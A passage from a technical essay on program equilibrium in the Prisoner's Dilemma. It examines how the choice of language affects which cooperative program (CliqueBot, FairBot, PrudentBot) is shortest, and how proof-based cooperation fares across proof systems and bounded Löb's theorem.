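This holds because putting the translator in front of the shortest V program for s gives a U program for s with length K_V(s) + c, and the shortest U program for s can't be longer than that. Swapping the languages gives K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + d, where d is the length of the shortest translator in the other direction. So for any s, the two description lengths differ by at most the length of the longer translator.

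Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* proves the same inequality for behaviours as well as strings, so it also covers programs such as FairBot. A translated CliqueBot still cooperates with its own copy if it refers to its text through a variable like `MyProgram`, because it then looks for the new text. If it instead carried a quoted copy of its original text, it would look for the old text and defect against its own new copy.

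Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives an example of a translator's length. Its interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight commands, takes 829 bits in Tromp's own language. Translating a description from Brainfuck into Tromp's language therefore never lengthens it by much more than 829 bits.

If an object's shortest description is a million bits long, the 829 bits of the Brainfuck interpreter add less than a tenth of one per cent. Müller accepts that a fixed constant does little harm when strings are long enough, but points out that artificial intelligence and physics often deal with short ones. Cooperative programs can be short too. Howard's CliqueBot uses the same trick as a program that prints its own text, and in a closely related language of Tromp's such a self-printing program takes only 132 bits, less than a sixth of the interpreter's length.

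The theorem does preserve some rankings. Suppose p is shorter than q in U by more than c + d. Then p is also shorter in V, because

K_V(p) ≤ K_U(p) + d < K_U(q) − c ≤ K_V(q).

The theorem allows the ranking of two programs to reverse if the gap between their lengths is smaller than the length of the translators. The rule compares programs that are all close to the minimum, so the gaps may well be much smaller than that.

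### How to make any program the shortest

For any eligible program, we can build a universal language in which it is the shortest eligible program. Let U be any language and P any eligible program written in U. We define a language V as follows.

```
0    means P
1x   means whatever x means in U
```

V is universal because it can run any U program with a 1 put in front. Every other program is therefore one bit longer in V than in U, while P is only one bit long. (If U counts an empty file as a program, the file `1` ties with `0`, and alphabetical order picks `0`.) P is as eligible in V as it was in U, as long as it uses the other file only by comparing it, running it or proving things about it.

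The construction adapts an example of Müller's. He takes a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program in an ordinary language. The chance that random input makes an ordinary machine print it is about 1 in 2^1,000,000. He then defines a machine that prints the string if its input starts with 0. If the input starts with 1, the machine runs the rest of it as the ordinary machine would. The chance that random input makes this new machine print the string is more than one half.

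Both versions are consistent with the invariance theorem. Translating a program from U to V adds one bit to its length, and a translator from V to U has to contain P. But the theorem doesn't restrict which program is shortest. Every eligible program is the shortest in some universal language, so none is the shortest in all of them.

Ordinary languages also have built-in instructions, and these can change the ranking just as building P into V does. So the ranking can depend on the language even if nobody would use V because its designer obviously built P into it.

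### Three small languages

Three hypothetical languages share a core. Each has names for a program's own text (`me`), the other program's text (`opp`) and the two moves. Each also has a conditional (`if`, followed by a test and two results), a supply of random bits and basic instructions for handling text. The languages differ in what else they provide.

- **Match** adds `same x y`, which is true if two texts are identical.
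- **Prove** adds `proves x y`, which is true if a search up to a fixed length finds a proof that x cooperates with y.
- **Run** adds `run x y`, which runs x against y and returns its move, and `chance`, which is true with probability ε.

If each word counts as one symbol, each of the three programs below takes six symbols in the language that suits it.

```
CliqueBot in Match:         if same me opp C D
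FairBot in Prove:           if proves opp me C D
Grounded FairBot in Run:    if chance C run opp me
```

In the other languages, the designer has to build the missing instruction from the core. Suppose this takes 20 symbols for text comparison, 10 for `chance`, 300 for an interpreter that can run other programs, and 2,030 for proof search. These figures are invented, but they roughly reflect how much work each instruction does.

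| | Match | Prove | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| **FairBot** | 2,036 | 6 | 2,036 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | 316 | 316 | 6 |

CliqueBot, FairBot and Grounded FairBot are each the shortest program in one language. Grounded FairBot randomises, so it is not eligible under the rule as stated. Even without it, the shortest program still depends on the language, since CliqueBot is the shortest in Match and Run and FairBot is the shortest in Prove.

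FairBot is so long in Match and Run because it needs the proof checker that Critch and colleagues left unwritten. The checker must contain the axioms, the rules of inference, a way to read formulas and a description of how programs run. In the table it takes up 2,000 of FairBot's 2,036 symbols, but FairBot would still be the longest of the three programs in Match and Run with any checker longer than 280 symbols.

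The table also shows that the invariance theorem guarantees little here. A translator from Prove to Match must define `proves`, which takes 2,030 symbols, and a translator in the other direction must define `same`, which takes 20. The theorem therefore guarantees the same ranking of two programs in both languages only if their lengths differ by more than 2,050 symbols, and FairBot and CliqueBot differ by only 20 in Prove.

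Suppose each designer independently chooses one of the three languages with equal probability, and their programs can read all three. Under the strict rule, they submit compatible programs only if they choose the same language, so each expects about 1.67 points. If the rule allowed Grounded FairBot, a designer using Prove would submit FairBot and one using Run would submit Grounded FairBot. Those two programs cooperate, so each designer's expected score would rise to about 2.11 points when ε is close to zero.

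The improvement comes from the programs' compatibility, which does not depend on their length. Critch and colleagues emphasise that their results about FairBot and CupodBot hold whatever language the programs use, even if the two programs in a game use different ones.

### Attempts to find a natural machine

Designers could avoid the problem if one universal language, or reference machine, were a better standard than the others. Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can imitate them. His contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs the million coin tosses as data to imitate the contrived one.

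He turns this into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one bit, it processes the rest of its input exactly as some machine would from the start, so each bit is a step from one machine to another. Müller feeds in random bits and follows only the steps that lead to universal machines. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would measure how natural each machine was. One could then average description lengths over all the machines, giving contrived ones little weight.

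But Müller proves that no such stable shares exist. He constructs an endless series of universal machines in which the i-th leads to the next unless i random bits are all zero. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.29, so with at least that probability the walk follows the series forever and never returns to its start. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

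Smaller sets of machines can have stable shares. In one example, every machine in the set resets to a particular universal machine whenever a particular string appears in its input, but someone has to choose the string and the machine. Müller also shows that relabeling the outputs of all the machines in any set that works gives another set that works equally well.

He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will fail, because the same objects can always be encoded as strings in several ways. He proves this for his own method and argues less formally that it holds in general. Designers could not remove the dependence by ignoring complicated relabellings, even if most are complicated, because they would again need a reference machine to measure how complicated a relabelling is.

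In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful". They consider a simpler test, which is to accept a machine if short translators exist in both directions between it and a reference machine. They point out that this only moves the problem to choosing the reference machine.

In the program game, the test fails even if the designers agree on a reference machine. Suppose they choose U. The language V, which has P built in, can run U programs by adding one bit to each. U can run V programs with a translator made of P and a few instructions. If P is short, both translators are short, so V passes the test. A limit on translator length can exclude a language with a million random bits built in, but not one with a short CliqueBot built in.

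Another approach is to use the most minimal language available. Tromp's binary lambda calculus encodes the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program is a function, using 00 to define a function, 01 to apply one, and a row of ones followed by a zero for a variable. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) argues that the language is simple because its interpreter is compact. A universal machine for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits.

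A language this small leaves less room for anyone to hide a favourite program, and it makes description lengths concrete. But Tromp still had to design input and output, which the lambda calculus lacks, and decide how a program recognises the end of its input. His byte-based version needs a different universal machine, of 355 bits. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several other tiny machines, including one called Keraia that encodes the lambda calculus differently. The paper's aim is to state theorems with explicit numbers in place of unknown constants, and any fixed machine would serve that purpose.

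A short self-interpreter also does not identify the most natural language. In one of his proofs, Müller uses a machine that ignores a leading 0 and starts again with the rest of the input, but behaves like some other universal machine after a leading 1. Its self-interpreter is the single bit 0. By this standard it is far simpler than Tromp's language, even though the other universal machine could be arbitrarily contrived.

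Many researchers fix a machine and accept an unknown constant. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from algorithmic information theory, uses an arbitrary universal machine on the grounds that its measures don't depend too much on the choice. This is reasonable for a theorem that holds up to a constant, but two designers who each picked an arbitrary machine would probably pick different ones.

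### When the constant matters

Outside the program game, description length is mainly used for prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method, from the 1960s, gives a higher probability to continuations of a sequence that have shorter descriptions. The invariance theorem does help here, because when the sequence follows a computable rule, the number of mistakes has a bound that depends on the sequence's description length. Changing the machine therefore changes the bound only by a constant, and enough data can make up for a poor choice of machine.

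*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No invariance theorem holds for AIXI. To show how badly AIXI can fail, Leike and Hutter choose a machine that gives a high probability to an environment where any departure from a certain fixed policy ends all future reward. AIXI then follows that policy for as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from doing so.

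In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI follows the policy and scores one third, although guessing at random would score one half. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that doing so is harmless. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that such agents can reduce the problem by exploring, for instance by sometimes acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from their current beliefs.

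A designer in a one-shot program game has the same difficulty as AIXI, but can't explore. She submits only one program, so no later data can correct a poor choice of language.

Even in prediction, the dependence on a machine doesn't always disappear. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reports that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

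Sterkenburg also questions whether these predictors favour simplicity at all. In his 2016 paper, he rewrites them as ordinary Bayesian predictors, which start with probabilities for various hypotheses and update them on the data. In this form, the apparent preference for simplicity is an assumption that a computable process (in a slightly extended sense) produces the data. *Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018) goes further and argues that the idea of simplicity as compressibility is problematic.

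If Sterkenburg is right, Solomonoff's predictors for different machines share only the assumption of computability. That assumption can't help designers choose a program, because CliqueBot, FairBot(k) and all their rivals are computable. To rank the programs by length, designers have to use the features that differ between machines.

### Why no general method finds the shortest program

Even if the designers agree on a language, they may be unable to identify the shortest eligible program, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually stops (the halting problem).

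No procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program cooperates with its own copy, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a program P that defects against every text except its own. Against its own text, P first runs M and then cooperates. P therefore cooperates with its copy if and only if M halts.

If the designers consider only programs that always halt, they can test for self-cooperation by running each program against its own text. But they still can't always tell whether a program is exploitable. The argument uses the following program, defined for any M.

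```
R(opp):
    if opp = me: return C
    if opp is DefectBot plus a comment of n characters
       and M stops within n steps: return C
    else: return D
```

R always halts, because it runs M for at most n steps, and it cooperates with a copy of itself. If M stops after 40 steps, for example, a DefectBot with a 40-character comment exploits R. If M never stops, no program can exploit R. So R is eligible if and only if M runs forever.

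A search can sometimes prove that R is exploitable by finding a long enough comment. But if the search finds nothing, the designer can't tell whether R is safe or she needs to try longer comments.

The same program shows that no general method can find the shortest eligible program in every language. The one-bit construction gives a language in which the file `0` means R. If M never stops, `0` is the shortest eligible program. If M does stop, R is exploitable, so the shortest eligible program is some other file. A method that worked for every language would therefore tell us whether M stops, which would again solve the halting problem.

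In any one language, the shortest cooperating program is a particular file, so some program trivially prints it. The difficulty is finding that file and confirming that no shorter one qualifies. Designers might be able to do this by reasoning if the language is as simple as Match, which has few short candidates. In a richer language, there may be a short program whose behavior nobody can determine.

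Instead of limiting the length of eligibility proofs, the designers could make the search finite by considering only programs up to a certain length, running each for a limited number of steps, and testing it only against opponents within the same limits. This can still take a lot of computation. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, there are nearly 17 million files of exactly six symbols, the length of the short programs above, and about 280 trillion pairs to run.

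The limits also affect the answer. If M stops after 40 steps, R passes if comments can have at most 30 characters and fails if they can have up to 50. Designers who set different limits could therefore choose different programs even in the same language.

Solomonoff's method has a similar problem. Sterkenburg (2026) presents the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, even though the sequence follows a computable rule.

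*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the usual replies to two objections conflict. To the objection that Solomonoff prediction depends on the choice of language, defenders reply that predictors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. To the objection that it is uncomputable, they reply that computable approximations can stand in for the ideal. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal, so defenders can't rely on both replies. A designer of a one-shot program can't appeal to convergence at all.

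### The reply that designers share a customary language

Designers need a language that each expects the other to use, even if it is not the best in any absolute sense, and programmers already have widely shared customs. Critch and colleagues, for example, write their programs in Python because it is widely known. The organisers of a program game may also specify a language so that the submitted programs can read each other. Either way, designers could look for the shortest eligible program in that language.

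This is a good reply, but it makes simplicity depend on convention. The designers first choose the same language because it is customary, which makes it a focal point, and only then use length to choose a file.

Choosing a language and then finding the shortest eligible file in it can still work better than looking for a famous program. Far more people know Python than know any particular CliqueBot, and the shortest eligible Python file could be the same for all of them even if nobody has published it. If each designer independently has an 80 per cent chance of using Python, both use it 64 per cent of the time. If they always find the right file in those cases and never match otherwise, each expects 2.28 points.

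Designers must also count length in the same way. A one-letter variable name saves characters but not symbols, if every name counts as one symbol. If half of the designers who use Python count characters and half count symbols, and the two measures select different files, two designers match only 32 per cent of the time and expect 1.64 points each.

They also need to agree on which libraries a program may use. If a standard library included a CliqueBot, importing it would probably be shorter than writing one, much as the file `0` is shorter than P. The library's maintainers could then decide which program is shortest.

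The most familiar language may also not be the one best suited to the problem. Critch and colleagues use Python for exposition but think research on these programs would probably be more efficient in a language built for formal verification, such as HOL or Coq. These languages come with proof checkers, so they resemble Prove more than Match, and FairBot could be much shorter in them relative to CliqueBot. One designer might then use the familiar language and submit a CliqueBot while another uses the better-suited language and submits a FairBot, and the two programs would defect against each other.

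## Whether proof-based cooperation survives different proof systems and length limits

Two designers may submit FairBots that search for proofs differently. One FairBot might search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA) and the other in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. One might stop after a million symbols and the other after a billion. The earlier proof that two FairBots cooperate assumed a single proof system and unlimited searches, so it doesn't cover these cases.

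### Two FairBots with different proof systems

Suppose both searches are unlimited, but FairBot A and FairBot B use different proof systems. Let a be the sentence "A cooperates with B" and b the sentence "B cooperates with A". The argument uses only the two programs' definitions and some basic arithmetic in each system.

1. Suppose A's system proves b. A's search then finds the proof, so A cooperates.
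2. A's search ended after finitely many steps, and B's system can confirm the result of any finite computation by going through it step by step. So B's system proves a.
3. B's search finds that proof, so B cooperates.
4. A's system can carry out the reasoning in steps 1 to 3. It therefore proves "if A's system proves b, then b".
5. By Löb's theorem, A's system proves b.
6. A therefore does find a proof and cooperates, and by steps 2 and 3 B cooperates too.

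Neither system has to contain the other. A's system must be strong enough for Löb's theorem, but B's only has to check finite computations, which even very weak systems of arithmetic can do.

Barasz and colleagues state a similar result, but they require the two systems to share a core that is strong enough for Löb's theorem and can prove that both systems contain it. If the core proved that both programs cooperate, both systems would prove it too, and both programs would find their proofs and cooperate. The core can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both programs cooperate.

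In one example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) plays against a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so the FairBots cooperate.

### A FairBot with a false axiom

If PA is consistent, then so is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove its own consistency. The added axiom is still false, and an idealised program can use it to exploit FairBot.

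The program looks through every proof in PA and cooperates only if it finds one that ends in a contradiction. FairBot's false axiom implies that such a proof exists. FairBot can therefore prove that the program will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates. But the program never finds such a proof and searches forever. If failing to halt counts as defection, the program gets 4 and FairBot gets 0.

No program that halts could exploit FairBot this way. If a program halts and defects, FairBot's proof system can prove this by tracing the computation. If the system also proved that the program cooperates, it would be inconsistent. So in a game that allows only halting programs, a consistent proof system is enough to protect FairBot, even if some of the system's axioms are false.

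### Why PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that uses ZFC

Different proof systems cause more trouble for PrudentBot, which checks in PA+1 that the other program defects against DefectBot. A FairBot that uses PA passes this check because PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent. A FairBot that uses ZFC would pass only if PA+1 could prove that ZFC is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, PA+1 can't prove that it is. ZFC proves everything PA+1 proves, so it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PrudentBot therefore defects. FairBot then finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and each designer gets 1 instead of 3.

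A much smaller difference causes the same failure. PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that uses PA+1, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues suggest running the check on DefectBot in a higher system, PA+n, where each step up adds the axiom that the previous system is consistent. This lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without adding risk, because it still needs a proof in PA that the other program cooperates with it. But ZFC proves that every PA+n is consistent, so no value of n is high enough for a FairBot that uses ZFC. PrudentBot would need a system such as ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent.

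A designer might choose ZFC for her FairBot because it can prove more about other programs. But other programs need an even stronger system to prove that ZFC is consistent. If 70 per cent of the other designers submit FairBots and 30 per cent submit PrudentBots that use PA+1 for the check on DefectBot, a FairBot that uses PA earns 3 points on average, while one that uses ZFC earns 2.4.

*Yet More Modal Combat*, an online essay, proposes a program that defects against CooperateBot without checking how its opponent would act against DefectBot. The program first searches a weak proof system for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it searches a strong system, and cooperates if it finds a proof there. CooperateBot's cooperation is easy enough to prove in the weak system, so the program defects against it.

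A comment on the essay describes a similar problem. This program cooperates with a FairBot only if FairBot's system can prove that the weak system is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that FairBot cooperates. If the weak system and FairBot's system are both PA, both programs defect.

Both problems arise because cooperation depends on proving that a search fails. Another system can confirm that a search succeeds by checking the proof it found, but an unlimited search that fails produces no such proof, and showing that it fails can require a stronger system. Two FairBots avoid this difficulty because each cooperates when its own search succeeds.

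### Löb's theorem for limited searches

For limited searches, write □_n P for "P has a proof of at most n symbols". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate", and a length limit f(k). In its 2016 form, the theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough and then states:

If ⊢ (for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then for some threshold k̂, ⊢ (for every k > k̂, p(k)).

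For two copies of FairBot(k), f(k) is k. If a proof of at most k symbols shows that they cooperate, both find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. The theorem then implies that they cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

The proof the programs need fits within the limit k because a single proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds one line that substitutes the number, which takes about log₂ k symbols in binary. A billion, for example, has 30 binary digits. The limit therefore grows much faster than the proof.

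Löb's argument also requires the system to prove that certain proofs exist. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, Critch writes ℰ(n) for the number of symbols that may be needed to prove that such a proof exists. The requirement that f(k) grow fast enough means roughly that f(k) must eventually exceed ℰ(c log k) for every constant c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the complete proof for two FairBots takes 10,000 + 50 log₂ k symbols. With k at 10,000, the proof takes about 10,660 symbols, so neither FairBot finds it and both defect. Raising k to 11,000 lengthens the proof only to about 10,670 symbols, so both find it and cooperate.

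If k is very small, FairBot(k) defects against everyone. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and the sentence FairBot tries to prove must describe both FairBot and its opponent. If describing FairBot alone takes 400 symbols, FairBot(300) can't prove that any program cooperates with it, so it behaves like DefectBot.

### The gap in the published proof

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem. Levine reports that he was using the model to audit a list of open problems and that it also proposed a repair. Critch posted a corrected hypothesis on X on 28 July. A version of the theorem has since been proved in Lean, in a proof calculus built for the purpose.

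Levine's open problem is to establish the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. Critch's proof compares how fast various functions grow and uses these comparisons inside the proof system. The difficulty seems to be that one function must outgrow another and the system must also be able to prove it.

For example, let p(k) be "PA has no contradiction of at most k symbols", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 if it is false. If PA is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so it grows fast enough. PA can also prove that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k. If p(k) is true, the conditional holds. If p(k) is false, f(k) is 0, and the conditional still holds because no proof has zero symbols, which makes □_f(k) p(k) false.

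The theorem as first stated would then give a proof in PA that PA has no contradiction of any length, which Gödel's theorem rules out. It fails here because PA can't prove that f keeps growing. This example doesn't affect FairBot, whose limit is k, because PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any multiple of log k.

Duclaux and colleagues later proved the bounded theorem in Lean for limits of this kind and for an ordinary proof system based on PA. About 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean go toward showing that the system can verify its own proofs within a limited length. Language models wrote most of the code, and Lean's checker verified it.

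Critch had expected ℰ(n) to grow in proportion to n, but Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument applies ℰ only to proofs much shorter than k.

### How large the limit must be

These results show that a threshold exists, but nobody has calculated it. A bound of degree 16 could make it look enormous, since (log₂ k)^16 stays below k only once k passes about 3 × 10^32. The real threshold may be far lower, because the degree of 16 is only an upper bound.

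Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. The question is how long the shortest proof of P might have to be, given a proof of k symbols that □P → P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give designers a number to use. He suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and tabulating the smallest length limit at which they cooperate.

Until someone finds the number, a designer could choose an extremely large limit. This doesn't make FairBot exploitable, but it can make the program impractical to run. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, there are about 10^120 strings of just 100 symbols for a FairBot to check one by one. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what their programs do instead of running the searches.

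### FairBots with unequal limits

Two designers who guess at a safe limit will probably choose different ones. Critch proves a theorem about programs that start with a basic limit and add an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's source code. Any two of these programs cooperate if both basic limits exceed a common threshold, even if the limits differ. The proof uses the bounded version of Löb's theorem, so it depends on the correction.

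The allowance gives each program room to reason about the other's limit, which is written in the other's code. If ℰ(n) grows in proportion to n, as Critch expects, an allowance of slightly more than 6ℓ² symbols is enough for an opponent whose source is ℓ symbols long. For a source of 1,000 symbols, that is about six million symbols.

Critch's theorem does not cover plain FairBots, which have no allowance, but the bounded theorem can apply if a simple rule relates their limits. Suppose one searches up to k symbols and the other up to 2k. When k is large, a proof of at most k/2 symbols that both cooperate leaves enough room to derive the sentence each program needs. The bounded theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k/2, so the two FairBots cooperate for large enough k.

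Two FairBots can still fail to cooperate if one's proof length limit is a number too long to write within the other's limit. A typical number with 10,000 decimal digits takes about 33,000 binary digits to write, and no description of it is much shorter. If one FairBot has such a number as its limit, a FairBot limited to proofs of 10,000 symbols can't state that the first will cooperate, so both defect.

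Critch uses a single proof system, as do Duclaux and colleagues, so their theorems don't cover FairBots that differ in both proof system and length limit. The argument for cooperation between different proof systems should extend to length-limited searches if each system can check the other's proofs in few enough steps, but this would have to be proved separately.

### What happens at a common limit

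Duclaux and colleagues study programs that all have the same limit k and use the proof system S. This system is PA with two extra symbols, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one move is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.

Because S treats the two moves alike, swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Duclaux and colleagues use this to settle what happens when FairBot(k) meets CupodBot(k), which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping C and D turns FairBot's code into CupodBot's and vice versa, so the two must make opposite moves against each other. If S is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

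The result holds for every k, but the argument requires equal limits. If the limits differ, swapping the moves produces a different pair of programs.

The table shows some of the results for FairBot(k). The proof limit is the same for every program that has one.

| Opponent | FairBot's move | Opponent's move | Payoffs | When this holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | D | D | 1, 1 | Every k |
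| **CupodBot** | D | C | 4, 0 | Every k |
| **CooperateBot** | C | C | 3, 3 | Every large enough k |
| **FairBot** | C | C | 3, 3 | Every large enough k |
| **CupodTrollBot** | C or D | C | 3, 3 or 4, 0 | Unknown which |

Machine-checking also corrected an earlier claim. Critch and colleagues had stated that CIMCIC's mirror image, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program once its proof-length limit is large enough. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because "if I cooperate" would be false. The program would then find a proof of the conditional and defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect.

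### When a failed search is hard to prove

CupodTrollBot, in the last row of the table, cooperates with every program except CupodBot(k). It identifies CupodBot(k) by searching for a proof that the opponent's source code is the same as CupodBot(k)'s, rather than by comparing the two directly.

```
CupodTrollBot(opp):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols
       that opp is CupodBot(k): return D
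    else: return C
```

FairBot isn't CupodBot, so this search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot will cooperate too if it can prove this within k symbols. That requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search, which also covers proofs of up to k symbols, fails.

A limited search is a finite computation, so if it fails, S can always prove that it does, for example by checking every string in turn. But Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that the proof can't always fit within k symbols.

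```
AntiBot(opp):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols
       that AntiBot(AntiBot) = D: return C
    else: return D
```

If AntiBot found a proof in S that it defects against itself, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, no such proof of at most k symbols exists, so AntiBot's search fails and it defects against itself. "AntiBot defects against itself" is therefore true, but S can't prove it in k symbols.

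AntiBot refers to its own move, whereas CupodTrollBot only searches for a proof that two texts are the same. CupodTrollBot's case depends on an open problem about consistency. If S could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, that proof could be extended to prove any short statement, including the false statement that FairBot is CupodBot. Proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails therefore also proves that S has no proof of a contradiction that short.

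Let Con(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. S can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n. Results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák show that the shortest proof of Con(n) in S has at least n^δ symbols, for some fixed δ above 0. If δ were one half, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would need at least 1,000 symbols.

According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. They call this the bounded consistency problem. They show that if FairBot(k) finds its proof about CupodTrollBot for large k, S can prove in only slightly more than k symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction up to a length slightly below k. Showing that these two programs cooperate would therefore settle the problem.

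If FairBot's proof is too long for its limit, CupodTrollBot's designer gets 0 even though her program cooperates. A FairBot with a much larger limit than CupodTrollBot's would find the proof and cooperate, so unequal limits can help in this case.

The same problem affects more useful programs. PrudentBot(k) must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is FairBot(k), PrudentBot must again prove that a search of length k fails. At a common limit, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC and its own copy if the necessary proofs fit within that limit, and defects against all three if they don't. Oesterheld's theorem that these designs are compatible assumes unlimited searches, so it doesn't show whether they cooperate when searches are limited.

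With unlimited searches, PrudentBot avoids this problem by using a stronger system. With limited searches, a designer could give PrudentBot more symbols for its check on DefectBot than for its search for a proof of cooperation. *Yet More Modal Combat* similarly suggests that its own program run two searches in the same system, one much longer than the other. The longer search can prove that the shorter one fails, by brute force if necessary.

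Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, which form 78 pairings. The outcomes of 69 pairings are known, and the other nine depend on whether certain proofs fit within the length limit. They run the analysis twice, first assuming that these proofs don't fit and then assuming that they do.

### What designers must have in common

Even with a consistent proof system and a high limit on proof length, FairBot needs to read the other program's code correctly. Suppose a program contains these lines.

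```
if 1/2 == 0: return D
else: return C
```

A program whose move depends on the result of 1/2 can defect in Python 2, where the result is 0, and cooperate in Python 3, where it is 0.5. If FairBot reads the program as Python 3 but the game runs it as Python 2, FairBot correctly proves that the Python 3 version cooperates, then cooperates with a program that defects and gets a payoff of 0.

The designers can write in different languages, but they need the same understanding of what each program's code does. The rules of the game could provide this by specifying how every program will run.

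FairBot designers don't have to agree on a proof system. Each needs a consistent one that can handle the necessary arithmetic, and each program's source code, which the other program can read, specifies the system it uses. PrudentBot designers need more in common, because PrudentBot checks that the other program defects against DefectBot, and this check requires a system strong enough to prove that the other program's system is consistent.

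The length limit is harder to choose without consultation, because it depends partly on how complicated the other designer's code is. Reasoning about a complicated proof checker takes more symbols. Levine asks whether the threshold grows only polynomially with the length of the programs. If it does, and someone finds an explicit bound, a designer could have her FairBot calculate a sufficient limit from the length of the other program.

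## Whether short cooperating programs are safe from exploitation

A designer who doesn't want to set a limit on proof length could submit a program that doesn't search for proofs. CooperateBot is the shortest, at two lines of Python, but it scores 0 against DefectBot, which scores 4. Each test she adds to CooperateBot makes the program longer, so she needs to know how much protection each one provides.

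### What each clause buys

The table starts with CooperateBot and adds one requirement at a time.

| Program | What it adds | Its payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff | Its payoff against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Nothing | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | Copies the other program's move, except when it cooperates outright | 1 − ε | 1 + 3ε | 3 |
| **FairBot** | Requires a proof that the other program cooperates | 1 | 1 | 3 |
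| **PrudentBot** | Also requires a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The first addition provides most of the protection. With ε at 0.05, DefectBot's payoff falls from 4 to 1.15, well below the 3 its designer could get by submitting a cooperative program. Grounded FairBot loses only 0.05 points on average.

FairBot removes the remaining loss of ε, but it needs a proof checker and can miss chances to cooperate. If ε is 0.05 and 20 per cent of opponents are DefectBots, replacing Grounded FairBot with FairBot raises the average score by 0.01 points per game. Suppose also that 1 per cent of opponents are conditional cooperators that Grounded FairBot can run but FairBot can't prove anything about. FairBot gets about 1 point against each of these instead of 3, which lowers its average by 0.02 points per game. FairBot, the longer program, is then safer but scores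 less overall.

PrudentBot's extra check earns it one more point against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever she does. Formally, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate with the virus by spreading it. If she cared about the virus as much as about her friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

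They also prove that a simpler test couldn't do the same job. Consider a program that decides only by what it can prove about the opponent's move against it. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves that this program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's search then succeeds, so FairBot's cooperation is provable, just as CooperateBot's is. The program can't tell the two apart and has to cooperate with both. To treat them differently, it must ask what its opponent does against some third program, such as DefectBot. (The program described earlier that combines a weak search with a strong one avoids this check, but fails to cooperate with a FairBot that uses the weak proof system.)

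If a share c of opponents are CooperateBots, the extra check gains PrudentBot c points per game on average. But if PrudentBot fails to cooperate with a share u of opponents that FairBot would have cooperated with, for instance because they use a stronger proof system, it loses 2u points per game. The check therefore raises PrudentBot's average score only if c is more than twice u.

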